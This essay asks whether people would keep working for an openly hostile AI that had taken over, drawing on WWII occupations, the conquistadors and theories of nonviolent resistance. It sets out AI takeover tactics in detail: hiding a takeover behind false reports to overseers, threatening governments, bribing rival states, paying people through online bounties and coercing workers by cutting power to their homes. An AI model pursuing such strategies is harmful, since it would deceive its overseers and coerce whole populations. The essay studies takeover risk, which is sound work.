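# Would people keep working for a hostile AI? The evidence of wartime occupations

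## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers on AI risk use "AI takeover" to mean AI systems overthrowing human governments and ruling in their place. Such systems might still depend, for months or years, on the people who run power stations, factories and transport. Nobody can directly observe whether those people would keep working, but workers in countries under military occupation have faced a similar choice, and historians have studied those occupations closely.

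If an AI announced overnight that it was in charge of a country and the government gave way, the morning shift at a power station supplying both a city and a large data center would have to decide whether to keep working. The day's load schedule would arrive as usual, but from a sender the crew had not chosen, and a turbine bearing that had been running hot all week would still need repair. By staying, the crew would be powering the system that overthrew its government. Going home would cut off the data center, but also the hospital, the water pumps and the crew's own homes.

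### Three conditions

The crew faces this decision only if the AI rules openly, people know it is hostile, and it still needs their work. An AI that meets the first two conditions is *openly hostile*. It rules by force or threat and no longer hides this, and people know that it does not care about human welfare.

An AI that hides its takeover gets people's labor without asking for it. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how this could happen. AI systems quietly take over the servers they run on, the humans in charge keep receiving "happy reports", and everyone keeps building server farms and robots for systems they believe to be obedient. The crew then comes to work as usual. Shulman expects a takeover to begin in secret if it can, because large server farms are easy to find and, early on, vulnerable. An AI might still reveal itself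 too soon, because it fears discovery or because a newer generation of AI systems is about to replace it. The power-station case therefore assumes that something has gone wrong for the AI too. It may be the less likely kind of takeover, but it is the kind in which workers' choices could still affect the outcome.

The question specifies that the AI is known to be hostile because a crew that trusts the new ruler to run the country better than the old one has little reason to walk out. That condition could easily fail, since an AI could promise good treatment and, as Shulman told Patel, people would find it hard to tell whether the promise was true. "Known to be hostile" can therefore only mean that most people believe the AI is hostile, while some of the crew doubt it or want to doubt it.

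A self-sufficient AI does not need human labor. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, uses the term for AI systems with their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots, which could maintain themselves and keep growing even if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee argue about how far off such systems are. They also discuss an earlier stage, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them step by step what to do. This *directed labor* requires little skill, so an AI could replace a striking technician with almost anyone willing to follow instructions. Lee thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts that people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how people behave under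 rulers they know to be enemies.

### The German occupations

An *occupation* is rule over a territory by a foreign armed power that the inhabitants did not choose. The German occupations of the Second World War are the natural place to start because the occupier ruled openly, most of its subjects regarded it as an enemy, and it could not fight its war without their work. The occupations also varied widely, which allows comparison. At its height the Nazi empire had 260 million subjects, twice the US population at the time, according to *Vichy-washies* (Grigg, 1982), a review of Werner Rings's history of the occupations. Germany took western and central Poland in 1939. Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France followed in 1940, and Yugoslavia, Greece and a broad belt of the Soviet Union in 1941.

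The historian Boris Mlakar sorts these territories by type of administration. Germany annexed some, such as Luxembourg and western Poland, in law or in practice. It put others under civilian officials and left the rest, including Belgium and Serbia, to the army. But a worker's life depended more on how much of the country's own government survived, and on what the Germans planned for the population, than on the type of administration. Norway and central Poland both had civilian administrations, yet life in them was very different.

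Denmark, at the mild end, fought for a few hours in April 1940 and then kept its king, cabinet and civil service under German supervision. The Danes held free elections as late as March 1943, in which the local Nazis won two percent of the vote, and the Germans did not impose martial law until that August. France also came to terms. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government, based in Vichy, kept two-fifths of the country free of German troops and remained formally sovereign over most of the rest. *Initial Choices and Conditions*, a chapter of the historian Aviel Roshwald's comparative study of the Axis occupations, attributes these terms to the navy France still had and the colonies from which it could have fought on. The arrangement lasted until November 1942, when Vichy lost control of its North African colonies.

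The Dutch and Norwegian governments fled to London, and German commissioners ruled through the officials who stayed behind. Such officials, along with local police and employers, are a ruler's *intermediaries*, the people through whom it gives its orders. Guidelines adopted by the Dutch government in 1937 told civil servants to remain at their posts under an enemy "in the interests of the population", and left them to judge when staying did more harm than good. The power-station crew would have to make the same judgment, probably without guidelines.

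Farther east, the Germans had little to supervise. Roshwald's *Occupied* finds that the defeated countries of Western Europe negotiated economic ties to Germany under duress, but on terms that still gave farmers, industrialists and administrators something to gain. In much of Eastern Europe it finds "naked exploitation" from the first day. German planners regarded the people of the conquered Soviet lands as fit only for enslavement or mass starvation. Poland, in Grigg's account, had to resist or die. It produced no chief collaborator, and it built an underground state with its own courts, schools and weapons workshops. Grigg's further claim that the whole country in effect went underground cannot be quite right, because the Warsaw Power Station ran throughout the war, according to the University of Warsaw Museum's *The Home Army's 'Krybar' Combat Group*.

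German rule was murderous in the east and milder in the west, but conditions in the west grew much harsher after 1941, as the war turned against Germany and it raised its *extraction*, the share of an occupied economy's output that it took for its own use. The Germans also set out to murder Jews everywhere, however they treated the rest of the population. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, concludes that they could not have killed on such a scale without the help of governments and individuals in occupied countries and in countries allied with Germany. Supervised government in the west spared most people a great deal of suffering, but it also supplied some of that help.

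### Compliance, collaboration, resistance

*Compliance* means doing the work or obeying orders without supporting the ruler. The Dutch officials who returned to work in May 1940 complied. *Collaboration* means knowingly helping the ruler more than one is forced to, whether for gain, from belief or to limit harm. Mlakar cites the car maker Renault, which volunteered to build tanks for the Germans. He contrasts it with the tire maker Michelin, which was in touch with the resistance but still had to do business with the occupier.

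*Resistance* is any deliberate act against the ruler. It ranges from *non-cooperation* (strikes, resignations, refusals) and *slowdown*, in which people stay at work but deliberately produce less or do worse work, to sabotage and armed attack. Norway's teachers resisted without violence, and *Navigating troubled waters* (Hetland, Karcher and Simonsen, 2020) compares their conduct with that of the Norwegian police. In February 1942 the country's Nazi party tried to force every teacher into a party organization, and teachers across the country protested. The German Security Police arrested about 1,100 of them and sent more than 500 to forced labor in the far north. Most eventually signed a paper saying they had joined, but by then the party had largely given up on making them teach its doctrine.

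The police, under much closer German control, mostly obeyed orders. Josef Terboven, the German commissioner, did not care much about schools, but he cared a lot about the police and would have cared about a power station too.

Historians disagree on how broadly to define "collaboration". Hetland and colleagues count any cooperation with the occupier, even under coercion. In *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944*, Lemmes (2008) requires that the cooperation be at least partly voluntary and go beyond finding a way to live alongside the occupier. The narrow definition is more useful for a question about work, because it distinguishes workers who keep a power station running from those who volunteer to build tanks for the occupier. Under the wide definition, both groups are collaborating.

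People at the time drew a similar line. The French thought it acceptable for a firm to take German army contracts as long as it did not push its staff to work too zealously or press them to go to Germany. Official advice was less clear. In a BBC broadcast of July 1941, Norway's exiled justice minister said that anyone who helped the Germans helped the enemy, but conceded in the same speech that public servants must endure "a certain connection" with them.

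The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, writing about France in 1968, distinguished what EHNE calls state collaboration from collaborationism. In state collaboration, a government works with the occupier out of necessity, willingly or not, to keep order and the economy going, which both sides want. Collaborationism is a personal choice that comes from conviction. The Vichy government is an example of the first, and the Nazi enthusiasts of occupied Paris are an example of the second, though under German pressure several of those enthusiasts entered the Vichy government.

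Rings sorted people by how far they identified with Nazism. His four types appear, with examples, in the essay *Collaboration with the Third Reich*:

- *Tactical* collaborators only pretended to cooperate. The Danish government is the standard case.
- *Neutral* collaborators adapted in order to survive. They include civil servants who stayed on and the millions of workers who took German jobs to escape hunger or unemployment. The historian István Deák thought they made up "the vast majority of the Europeans".
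- *Conditional* collaborators accepted part of the Nazi program, or hoped for a settlement within a German-run Europe. The Netherlands Union, with some 800,000 members, was their most successful movement.
- *Unconditional* collaborators wanted a German victory for its own sake. On average fewer than two percent of the population supported them.

Most of what Rings called neutral collaboration is compliance as defined above. This difference in wording can mislead, because the claim that "most Europeans collaborated" is true in Rings's sense of the word but false in Lemmes's.

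An engineer who repairs a turbine bearing at the power station could fit any of Rings's categories, depending on her motive. She is neutral if she does it for wages to support her family, and tactical if she does it to avoid suspicion while she passes drawings of the plant to people planning to retake it. She is conditional if she finds the AI's rule tolerable provided it keeps a promise to leave the city alone, and unconditional if she thinks it ought to rule. If a surviving ministry orders the repair to keep the hospital running, that is state collaboration, whatever her motive. In every case, the repair is the same and the data center gets the same amount of power.

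Occupied Europe had plants like this. At Vemork in Norway, a hydroelectric works made heavy water, which German physicists wanted for their nuclear research. When the Germans demanded still more, the top management of the owner, Norsk Hydro, protested, and the managing director ended up in a concentration camp. Meanwhile, Jomar Brun, who managed the heavy-water unit, was among the staff sending photographs and sketches of it to London, according to Hydro's *The Heroes of Telemark*. In Warsaw, the power station served a city under German rule for almost five years. Then, in August 1944, a unit of the Polish underground army seized it, stopped the Germans from shutting it down and kept the city's electricity on. A fitter who had maintained the turbines in 1943 had therefore helped both the occupier and the insurgents.

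Grigg found Rings's categories more confusing than enlightening. They are confusing as labels for people, because people moved between them, and after the German defeat at Stalingrad in 1943 it became hard to tell working *with* the conqueror from working *for* him. The categories are more useful for predicting when people would stop working. The neutral engineer would stop when her wages no longer bought food, the conditional one when the AI broke its promise, and the tactical one when her friends outside told her to.

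### Three views

One view is that most people would keep working for an openly hostile AI, because they need food and power themselves and because refusing alone is dangerous and changes nothing. A second is that many would refuse, or would work so badly that the AI could not keep its machines running. A third is that workers could bargain for better terms because the AI would need their labor. These views overlap, since bargaining requires people who mostly work but can credibly threaten to stop.

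Part of the disagreement is about how many people the AI would need to sustain it. Cotra thinks a few thousand may one day be enough. The AI could coerce that many people or recruit willing defectors, so a general refusal to work would hardly matter. Lee's guess is closer to tens of millions, which would require something like a functioning society.

The views also draw on different parts of the record. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, a study of occupied France, shows how a population may acquiesce to foreign rule or actively collaborate with it, despite the common expectation that nationalism makes people resist. Grigg, following Rings, stresses the later years, when labor conscription and the prospect of German defeat spread resistance widely. Both can be right about France at different dates. Neither settles what people do once they believe the ruler means to kill them when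 the work is done. Poland and the occupied Soviet Union are better evidence on that question than France.

Whether people refuse is a separate question from whether their refusal works. A Norwegian policeman who fled in 1944 thought it useless to refuse to arrest someone the Germans wanted, because the Germans would make the arrest themselves. A turbine fitter has more power to stop the work if nobody else can do the repair, but is in the same position as the policeman if the AI can talk a stranger through it over an earpiece.

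All of this assumes that an AI would be enough like an occupying army for the comparison to hold. Shulman thinks an AI would be far better at control. Armies have struggled to suppress local insurgents, but an AI could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones of billions of phones, and he expects no rebellion to survive that. An AI's motives may also differ. Patel observed in the same conversation that a human conqueror usually has reason to keep the population alive, because the people are much of what makes the territory valuable. An AI would have that reason only as long as it needed human workers.

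## The case that most people would keep working

People who think most workers would comply usually argue that an AI could act through governments. If it could make a government surrender, it would not have to win over the crew of a power station, because the ministry, the police and the plant's managers would pass its orders down. Carl Shulman made the fullest version of this argument to Patel in 2023, but he was explaining how an AI could gain control of states and said little about how workers would behave. Applying his account to a power station's crew therefore requires some further reasoning.

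### Threats, offers and human factions

Shulman imagined an AI that has acquired a weapon able to kill most people. A government that discovered a takeover might otherwise destroy the data centers, but this threat would force it to treat the AI as it treats a nuclear-armed state. Patel objected that a government should accept even terrible losses rather than lose power for good, since everything the AI asked for would help it take over. Shulman doubted that leaders would reason this way. They would weigh certain death now against a promise of good treatment that might be true, and the AI might ask only that they not interfere while it built machinery that could survive without people.

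The AI could also threaten selectively. Shulman thinks large numbers of people might submit or hand over their states if the AI could protect those who surrendered while others visibly died. It could use information from hacked computers to locate leaders and threaten them one by one.

Shulman suggested that, besides making threats, the AI could offer states that had fallen behind in AI the technology to catch up, in exchange for workers and infrastructure to build robots and server farms. Some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to check. The AI could also tell a government that if it declined, another would accept. Patel found it hard to believe that any government would be stupid enough to agree. Shulman replied that the AI would have plausible arguments, including that treating its helpers well afterwards would require little of it. He was more cautious about propaganda, which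 he did not consider a "magic weapon" because people often resist persuasion.

He concludes that human factions, each looking after itself, could plausibly do "much of the work of subjugating humanity". The power station might then still get its load schedule from the energy ministry, and a fitter who refused to work would face her own country's police. Small German staffs governed much of Western Europe in a similar way, through local officials.

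### The conquistadors' allies

Shulman supported this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztecs were local people. He credited the comparison to an unnamed OpenAI employee, probably Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there at the time and had already published *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). The essay describes how three small forces conquered much larger societies through unusually skillful diplomacy and technology that was better, but not overwhelmingly so.

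Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him until an uprising drove the Spaniards out the following summer. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies for the final assault in May 1521, so at most about one soldier in eighty was Spanish. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually had about a thousand European soldiers and also depended on allies he found in local conflicts.

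The capture of emperors tells us more than the battles do about whether people would keep working. Once Pizarro held the Inca emperor, he could direct a population he could not have controlled by force, because the orders still came from its own ruler. Kokotajlo imagines something similar with AI, where one group of people takes advice from AI systems and defeats another group. By the end, the AI advisers are the real rulers and use the people who obey them against those who rebel.

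Some of Kokotajlo's readers objected that European diseases explained the conquests better than diplomacy did. He replied that disease had no part in Afonso's success, and that smallpox had struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo is not a historian. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading some history books had not changed his overall opinion.

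The economist James D. Miller used the same conquest to explain why a powerful AI might need human help. In his essay *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors*, several groups of AI systems compete to take over. A group that waits grows stronger, but a rival may seize the data centers first. Human allies could let a group strike before it was strong enough to win alone. Miller adds that an AI unsure of its dominance would have more reason to use terror than one that could win easily. An AI that still needs a power-station crew is insecure in this way, so the crew should expect it to be harsh.

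### Ways to get people to work

An AI could also deal with workers directly. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lists four ways it might obtain human labor:

- It could pay people, including people willing to do illegal work.
- It could promise them wealth, power, health or happiness.
- It could persuade them, through deception, moral or ideological appeals, or messages designed to be as convincing as possible.
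- It could coerce them with blackmail or physical threats.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a similar list. He expects a superintelligent AI to earn or steal a great deal of money and break into most computer systems, perhaps within weeks, and then to get people around the world to do what it wants by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them. Byrnes also thinks such an AI could eventually rebuild industry without people, so it would need human labor only temporarily. Carlsmith is less sure that an AI seeking power would get it. He thinks the usefulness of these methods depends on how much of the economy still runs on human labor and how much automated machinery the AI already controls.

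Some of these methods would work less well for an openly hostile AI. People are harder to trick once they know who is giving the orders, and they would have less reason to trust the AI's promises. Payment would lose the least force. A worker who distrusts her employer's long-term plans can still buy food with this month's wages, and an AI that controlled the banks could decide who got paid. It could also hire people online who live far from any plant. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, looked at Moltbook, a site where AI agents interact with one another, and asked what would happen once agents offered "paid bounties for tasks they would like humans to do". Someone paid to drive a truck or replace a cable might never learn what the job was for.

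### Families on the same grid

Even without pay or threats, a power-station crew would have a strong reason to keep working, because their own homes are on the same grid as the data center. Shutting the station down would hurt their families at once, but the AI might keep running for some time, since data centers commonly have backup generators. In a partial strike, an AI that controlled the grid could cut off residential districts first and send the remaining power to its servers.

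Decent people would have a reason to comply, because refusing to work could harm others. An operator who hates the AI may still think it wrong to cut off a hospital. The Dutch guidelines of 1937 similarly asked officials to stay at their posts for the sake of the population. The AI would not need to threaten the operator, and her neighbors would probably want her to go to work.

The argument is strongest for power, water, food and medicine, which people cannot do without for long. It is much weaker for a factory making AI chips or robots, because closing it would not deprive families of essentials. The workers there would still need their wages, but they would do less harm by stopping. The argument also depends on the layout of the grid. If operators could disconnect the data center without cutting off the city, concern for their families would no longer be a reason to keep supplying the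 data center, though they might still be afraid to disconnect it.

### Why nobody refuses first

Even if the crew decided that stopping the plant was worth the harm, each member would still face a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would gain if enough people acted but each person does better by leaving it to others.

Imagine a station with 100 operators that stops if 41 of them refuse to work. All of them want it stopped, and each values that outcome at 20 points, after allowing for the harm a blackout would do. Anyone who refuses has an 80 percent chance of punishment, which costs 10 points. One operator's refusal makes the difference only if exactly 40 others refuse, and she puts the chance of that at 5 percent. Her decision then looks like this:

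- expected gain from refusing: 0.05 × 20 = 1
- expected cost of refusing: 0.80 × 10 = 8

She goes to work. The other 99 make the same calculation, so the plant keeps running even though every operator wants it to stop. If they had all refused together, each would have gained 20 points and lost 8 on average, a net gain of 12.

In general, refusing is worthwhile only when the chance of being decisive, multiplied by the value of stopping the plant, exceeds the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. With the values of 20 and 10 unchanged, the operator's chance of being decisive would have to be above 40 percent, or the chance of punishment below 10 percent.

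Five percent is a generous estimate. If each of the other 99 operators independently had a 40 percent chance of refusing, the probability that exactly 40 would refuse is about 8 percent. With a 30 percent chance each, it is below 1 percent. An operator who thinks her colleagues are even slightly too timid therefore has almost no practical reason to refuse.

Operators are even less likely to refuse if stopping the plant would harm their families. Suppose stopping it is worth 20 points to each operator before counting the blackout, and the harm to their household from the blackout subtracts 15. The net benefit is then 5 points, and the expected gain from refusing falls to a quarter of a point. If the blackout subtracts more than 20, the operators no longer want to stop the plant at all. An AI could increase the harm to their families by making sure residential districts lost power first.

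Governments can fail in the same way. A discussion of AI scenarios on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which draws on conversations with Kokotajlo, describes how Native leaders often invited Europeans into their disputes despite knowing the danger. A leader losing a civil war might offer the British a foothold in return for military aid, and the other side would then have to make a deal with the French. Each deal made sense to the people who made it, but Europeans eventually held the whole country. A government that accepted an AI's technology because its rival might accept first would make the same mistake.

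### How far the calculation holds

The example assumes that the operators decide separately, that they care only about the result, and that the risk of punishment stays the same however many refuse, and any of these assumptions can fail.

If the operators can organize, the outcome may change. An operator who knows that exactly 40 colleagues will refuse also knows that her own refusal will stop the plant. She would gain 20 points and lose an expected 8, so she should join them. Forty-one people who trust one another can therefore sustain a strike, even under the same threat of punishment. Building that trust is difficult, particularly under the surveillance Shulman expects, but people under a hostile occupier have sometimes managed it, as Norway's teachers did when they protested together in 1942.

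People also refuse for reasons other than the hope of succeeding. If an operator values not having worked for the AI at more than 7 points, she is better off refusing, whatever her colleagues do. Some people might value it that much out of pride, loyalty or religious belief. A few such operators would not stop the plant, but they would make it easier for others to believe that 41 might refuse.

The fixed risk of punishment may be the least realistic assumption. An AI can remove one operator and run the station with the other 99, but it cannot easily remove 41 if nobody else knows the work. If the operators realize this, the threat becomes less frightening as more of them refuse. Directed labor would make the threat credible again by making replacements easier to find.

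### From surrender to useful work

Even if these arguments are right about obedience, the AI also needs the work done well. The threats Shulman describes could make a president order the crew to the plant, but whether a repaired turbine bearing lasts depends on the fitter's skill and how much she cares about the job. A frightened government can hand over buildings and police forces much more easily than it can ensure careful maintenance. The argument from shared dependence better explains why someone would work carefully, because a fitter who wants to keep the hospital supplied has her own reason to repair the bearing properly. She would have no such reason at a robot factory, where fear alone might bring in a full shift of people who do poor work.

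The conquistadors are a weaker precedent than they first appear. Their local allies resented Aztec rule and hoped to gain from its fall. Kokotajlo notes that Tlaxcala, the city that sheltered Cortés after his defeat, was already thinking about rebelling. These allies were collaborators with their own aims, so they are poor evidence about people who merely comply. Local people also did not always cooperate. Many city-states stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to remain neutral, and some joined Cortés and later left him. In Peru, Pizarro's puppet ruler Manco Inca escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital.

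The allies also did not know how their alliance with the Spanish would turn out. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region. Miller says that the Spanish gave their allies substantial long-term benefits, and he takes this as a sign that an AI might keep some promises to protect its reputation. On either account, the allies had much more reason to hope when they chose sides than people facing an openly hostile AI would have. The analogy therefore better fits an AI whose intentions are still in doubt, or a society so divided that some people fear their human enemies more than they fear the AI.

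The sources are also a problem. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spanish letters and memoirs of the conquest present it as a just war. Writers making that case had good reason to emphasize how willingly local people joined the Spanish.

Wartime occupations can test the argument more directly. The argument would look much weaker if workers had often refused when punishment was likely and success unlikely, or had shut down services their own families relied on. Refusals that spread without a union, church or profession to organize them would count against the collective action argument in particular. Poor output from fully staffed plants would be just as damaging, because an AI needs that output to run its servers. High attendance would support the argument only modestly, because workers who are quietly bargaining with a ruler also turn up most days.

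## The case that people would refuse or that the work would fail

Timothy B. Lee doubts that people would put up with directed labor, in which an AI tells them what to do through an earpiece. In his 2026 discussion with Cotra, he agreed that an AI might one day run a whole society this way "if you had willing human bodies", but he did not expect people to be willing and did not want them to be. He gave no reason for his doubt.

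His other writing offers some support. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI of a book that predicts human extinction, Lee argues that wars, elections and other large social systems are too complex for any intelligence to understand and control completely. If he is right, an AI could misjudge what its workers will tolerate and learn this only when they walk out. He also points out that people could ask other AI systems for advice, which might help a crew trying to organize.

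The researcher John Clark Levin (2026) goes further and expects people to fight. He is responding to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, many of them as a side effect of AI-run industry spreading across the planet. Levin thinks people are unlikely to die so passively, and would resist desperately if they could see that the oceans were going to boil. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions of people and tolerates the rest, so he expects about 89 percent of people to die if an AI takes over.

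Levin writes about fighting rather than working, and about people who know they are about to die. The power-station crew has to decide earlier, when it knows that the AI does not care about human welfare but may not know what the AI will do later. Levin's argument still matters for an AI that needs workers, because the AI cannot exterminate them without losing their labor. Redwood Research makes a related point, that an AI might kill fewer people in order to keep human allies for a time. Levin also counts electric grids among the defenses that keep people alive in such a conflict, so a crew that shut down its station would weaken the resisters as well as the AI.

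### Power that subjects can withdraw

The idea that rulers depend on their subjects is centuries old. In about 1548, Étienne de La Boétie, a French student of about eighteen, asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why a million people would obey one man. A tyrant, he wrote, has only two eyes and two hands, so the eyes that spy for him and the hands that strike for him must belong to his subjects. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed", he told them. They would not need to attack the tyrant, who would fall like a statue that had lost its pedestal.

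La Boétie made an exception for nations that have to serve because they lost a war. He wrote that nobody should be amazed when they obey. An AI that took power by force would fall under this exception. Harry Kurz, who translated the essay into English in 1942, nonetheless thought it would show the oppressed peoples of his day a sure way to freedom.

La Boétie also believed that the first generation under a tyrant obeys because it is forced to, while later generations obey willingly, out of habit, because they have known nothing else. If he was right, people would be most likely to refuse in the early years of an AI's rule, which is also when the AI would need them most.

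The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed the idea into a theory of how nonviolent resistance works. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command
- human resources, the number of people who obey and help
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology
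- material resources, including money, transport and communications
- sanctions, the punishments a ruler can impose

An openly hostile AI would have almost no authority of its own, although it might borrow some by issuing orders through a ministry. It would have a great deal of knowledge, but it would need people for much of the other support a ruler needs until its machines could replace them. Sharp thinks that people can withhold this support. He adds that losing officials and technicians weakens a ruler disproportionately, so losing even a few turbine fitters would matter.

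Sharp argues that rulers cannot rely on punishment alone, because it works only if people fear it enough to obey and because rulers need helpers to carry it out. He adds that rulers need more than "grudging, outward forms of compliance", and that the more detailed their control is, the more help they need. This last claim may hold only for human rulers, since an AI could watch people without hiring informers.

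Sharp argues that refusal can bring down a regime only if it is widespread and continues through the punishment that follows. It also has to come from groups, such as churches, professions or towns, because a united ruler can deal with unorganized subjects one at a time. This is close to the collective action argument for compliance. The two sides disagree largely about whether such groups would survive an AI's takeover and be able to act.

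### Martin's criticism and the reply

Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic of Sharp, thinks Sharp makes withdrawing consent look too easy. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), he argues that a simple division between rulers and subjects neglects the structures in which people live. Factory workers could in principle leave together and start production somewhere else, but in practice the police would evict them from the new site and their old employer would hire replacements.

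Pay, skill, status, gender and ethnicity divide workers. Some owe the regime favors or have taken part in its crimes. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone both gives and receives orders, so it is hard to say who the ruler is. A community's ability to resist also depends on its technology. One that can feed and shelter itself can hold out against an aggressor better than one that relies on distant suppliers, and modern cities are among the least self-reliant communities.

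Martin acknowledges that Sharp could reply that his six sources already cover these matters, with technology, for example, under material resources. Sharp also discusses structure directly, arguing that a society with many strong, independent organizations can limit its rulers, while one whose organizations have lost their independence usually cannot. Martin answers that such organizations do not always side with their members. Many trade unions, once established, have opposed strikes that their own members started.

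Martin concedes that Sharp's theory works best against an obvious oppressor, and an openly hostile AI would be one. He also thinks the theory is useful to activists, who often know the local power structures well enough to fill in what it omits. His criticism still weakens Sharp's case on one point, because Sharp explains what would happen if enough people withdrew their help, but not how often they would manage to do it.

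Iain Atack, another scholar of nonviolence, would add Antonio Gramsci's concept of hegemony to the theory. Hegemony is the process by which most people come to accept a ruling group's dominance as inevitable and even desirable. This helps the case for refusal, at least at first, because an AI that had just seized power would have had no time to make its rule seem natural.

A blunter objection is that a ruthless ruler can kill anyone who refuses. Martin replies in *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, 2010) that killing requires police, soldiers and executioners, and people to feed, clothe and arm them, all of whom can also refuse. An AI might instead use armed machines, which would not refuse orders. But the machines would need electricity and spare parts, so Martin's answer would still partly apply as long as people supplied them.

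### How refusal can spread suddenly

In the earlier example of 100 operators, each decided without knowing what the others would do. Real workers can often watch one another, so a small refusal can grow very quickly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), explains how by giving each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person joins them. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone. Granovetter would expect teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, because they have more to lose.

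Suppose 100 operators have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The operator with a threshold of 0 goes home. That is enough to make the operator with a threshold of 1 leave, and those two departures are enough for the operator with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 have left.

If the operator whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first operator still goes home, but nobody is willing to follow just one person, so the other 99 stay at work. The crew's attitudes are almost identical, with the average threshold rising only from 49.5 to 49.51, but one person walks out instead of all 100.

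Under Granovetter's general rule, if a share *r* of the crew has refused so far, the share refusing in the next round is *F(r)*, the proportion of people whose thresholds are at or below *r*. Refusal stops spreading when *F(r)* = *r*.

Refusal can also jump suddenly when thresholds follow a bell curve rather than being evenly spaced. Suppose the average threshold is 25. With a standard deviation of 12, refusal stops at about 4 operators out of 100, but with a standard deviation of 13, virtually everyone refuses. The wider spread adds a few more people who will refuse when almost no one else has, and they are enough to set off the rest.

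Granovetter warns that inferring people's attitudes from what a group does is risky. If everyone at a power station turns up for work, they might accept the AI's rule, or they might hate it and be waiting for someone else to leave first. This makes the case for refusal harder to dismiss, but also harder to test, because its supporters can claim that any quiet workplace would go on strike if one more person were willing to walk out.

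The basic model also assumes that people who join a walkout stay in it, but a hostile ruler would certainly try to remove them. An AI could have the first operator arrested before anyone followed her. It could also hide refusals. People respond only to walkouts they know about, and an AI that controlled the phone network could keep news of one from reaching the next station. It would have more trouble hiding an operator's absence from the people who work beside her. Organization would help a walkout spread. If a union brought out ten operators at once, it would no longer matter that nobody had a threshold of 1.

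### Turning up and working badly

All of this is about open refusal. People often combine it with a separate claim, that workers would turn up but do their jobs too badly to keep complex industry running. Sharp mentions both outright refusal and "deliberately incompetent assistance" as ways for skilled people to weaken a ruler. But someone might well do one without ever considering the other.

One person can do poor work alone and in secret, whereas open refusal usually succeeds only if others join in. The operators in the earlier example valued stopping the plant at 20 points and counted punishment as a loss of 10. Suppose that one operator can reduce the plant's useful output by 1 percent through careless work, and that she values this at 1 percent of 20, or 0.2 points. She gains that amount whatever her colleagues do, so careless work is worthwhile if her chance of punishment is below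 2 percent. That is a low threshold, but a supervisor who would see at once that she had gone home may never learn that she left a bolt loose.

People can also work badly without intending to. A hungry, frightened or exhausted fitter makes mistakes, and she needs no courage to make them.

Bad work matters most where a job depends on initiative. An order has to specify what to do, but much of the work in a complex plant is noticing problems that nobody has mentioned. Lee gives the example of semiconductor fabs, the factories that make computer chips. He thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. He suspects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and still need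 people because machines sometimes break. If so, the work left to people would be the hardest to specify in an order.

Electricity grids have a similar problem. Automatic controls handle most of the second-to-second balancing of supply and demand, but after a storm, dispatchers and field crews must work out what has failed and what they can safely switch back on. A crew that waited for instructions at every step could obey all of them and still leave a city without power for an extra day. In a chemical plant, an experienced operator may hear a pump change pitch before any alarm sounds, and if she doesn't report it, she is hard to punish because nobody else heard it.

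Cotra gives two reasons why an AI could overcome this. Companies have a financial incentive to automate such work, so they may train AI systems on the workers' unwritten knowledge before any takeover. A sufficiently capable AI could also learn an unfamiliar task from textbooks and by trial and error, doing it badly at first. If every pump had a microphone, the AI might not need an operator to listen to them. But trial and error would be risky if a mistake could cut the power to the AI's own servers.

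Like the power-station crew, workers at a chemical plant would have their own reason to be careful, because a botched repair can kill them. Workers at a chip fab could ruin chips without hurting themselves, so the argument that people would do poor work is most convincing for fabs. But an AI could keep running for some time on the chips it already had, so bad work there would slow its growth long before it threatened its survival.

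### Evidence against each claim

The claim about open refusal would be weakened if workers in occupied countries usually kept working even where punishment was mild and they had unions or churches to organize them. Strikes that began but failed to spread would also count against it, as would walkouts over rations that ended as soon as food arrived. Granovetter's model allows people who hate their ruler to stay quiet for a long time, so several quiet years in many countries would be much stronger evidence against the claim than one quiet year in one country. Levin's expectation of desperate resistance can be tested more severely, by checking whether people kept working after they understood that the occupier meant to kill them.

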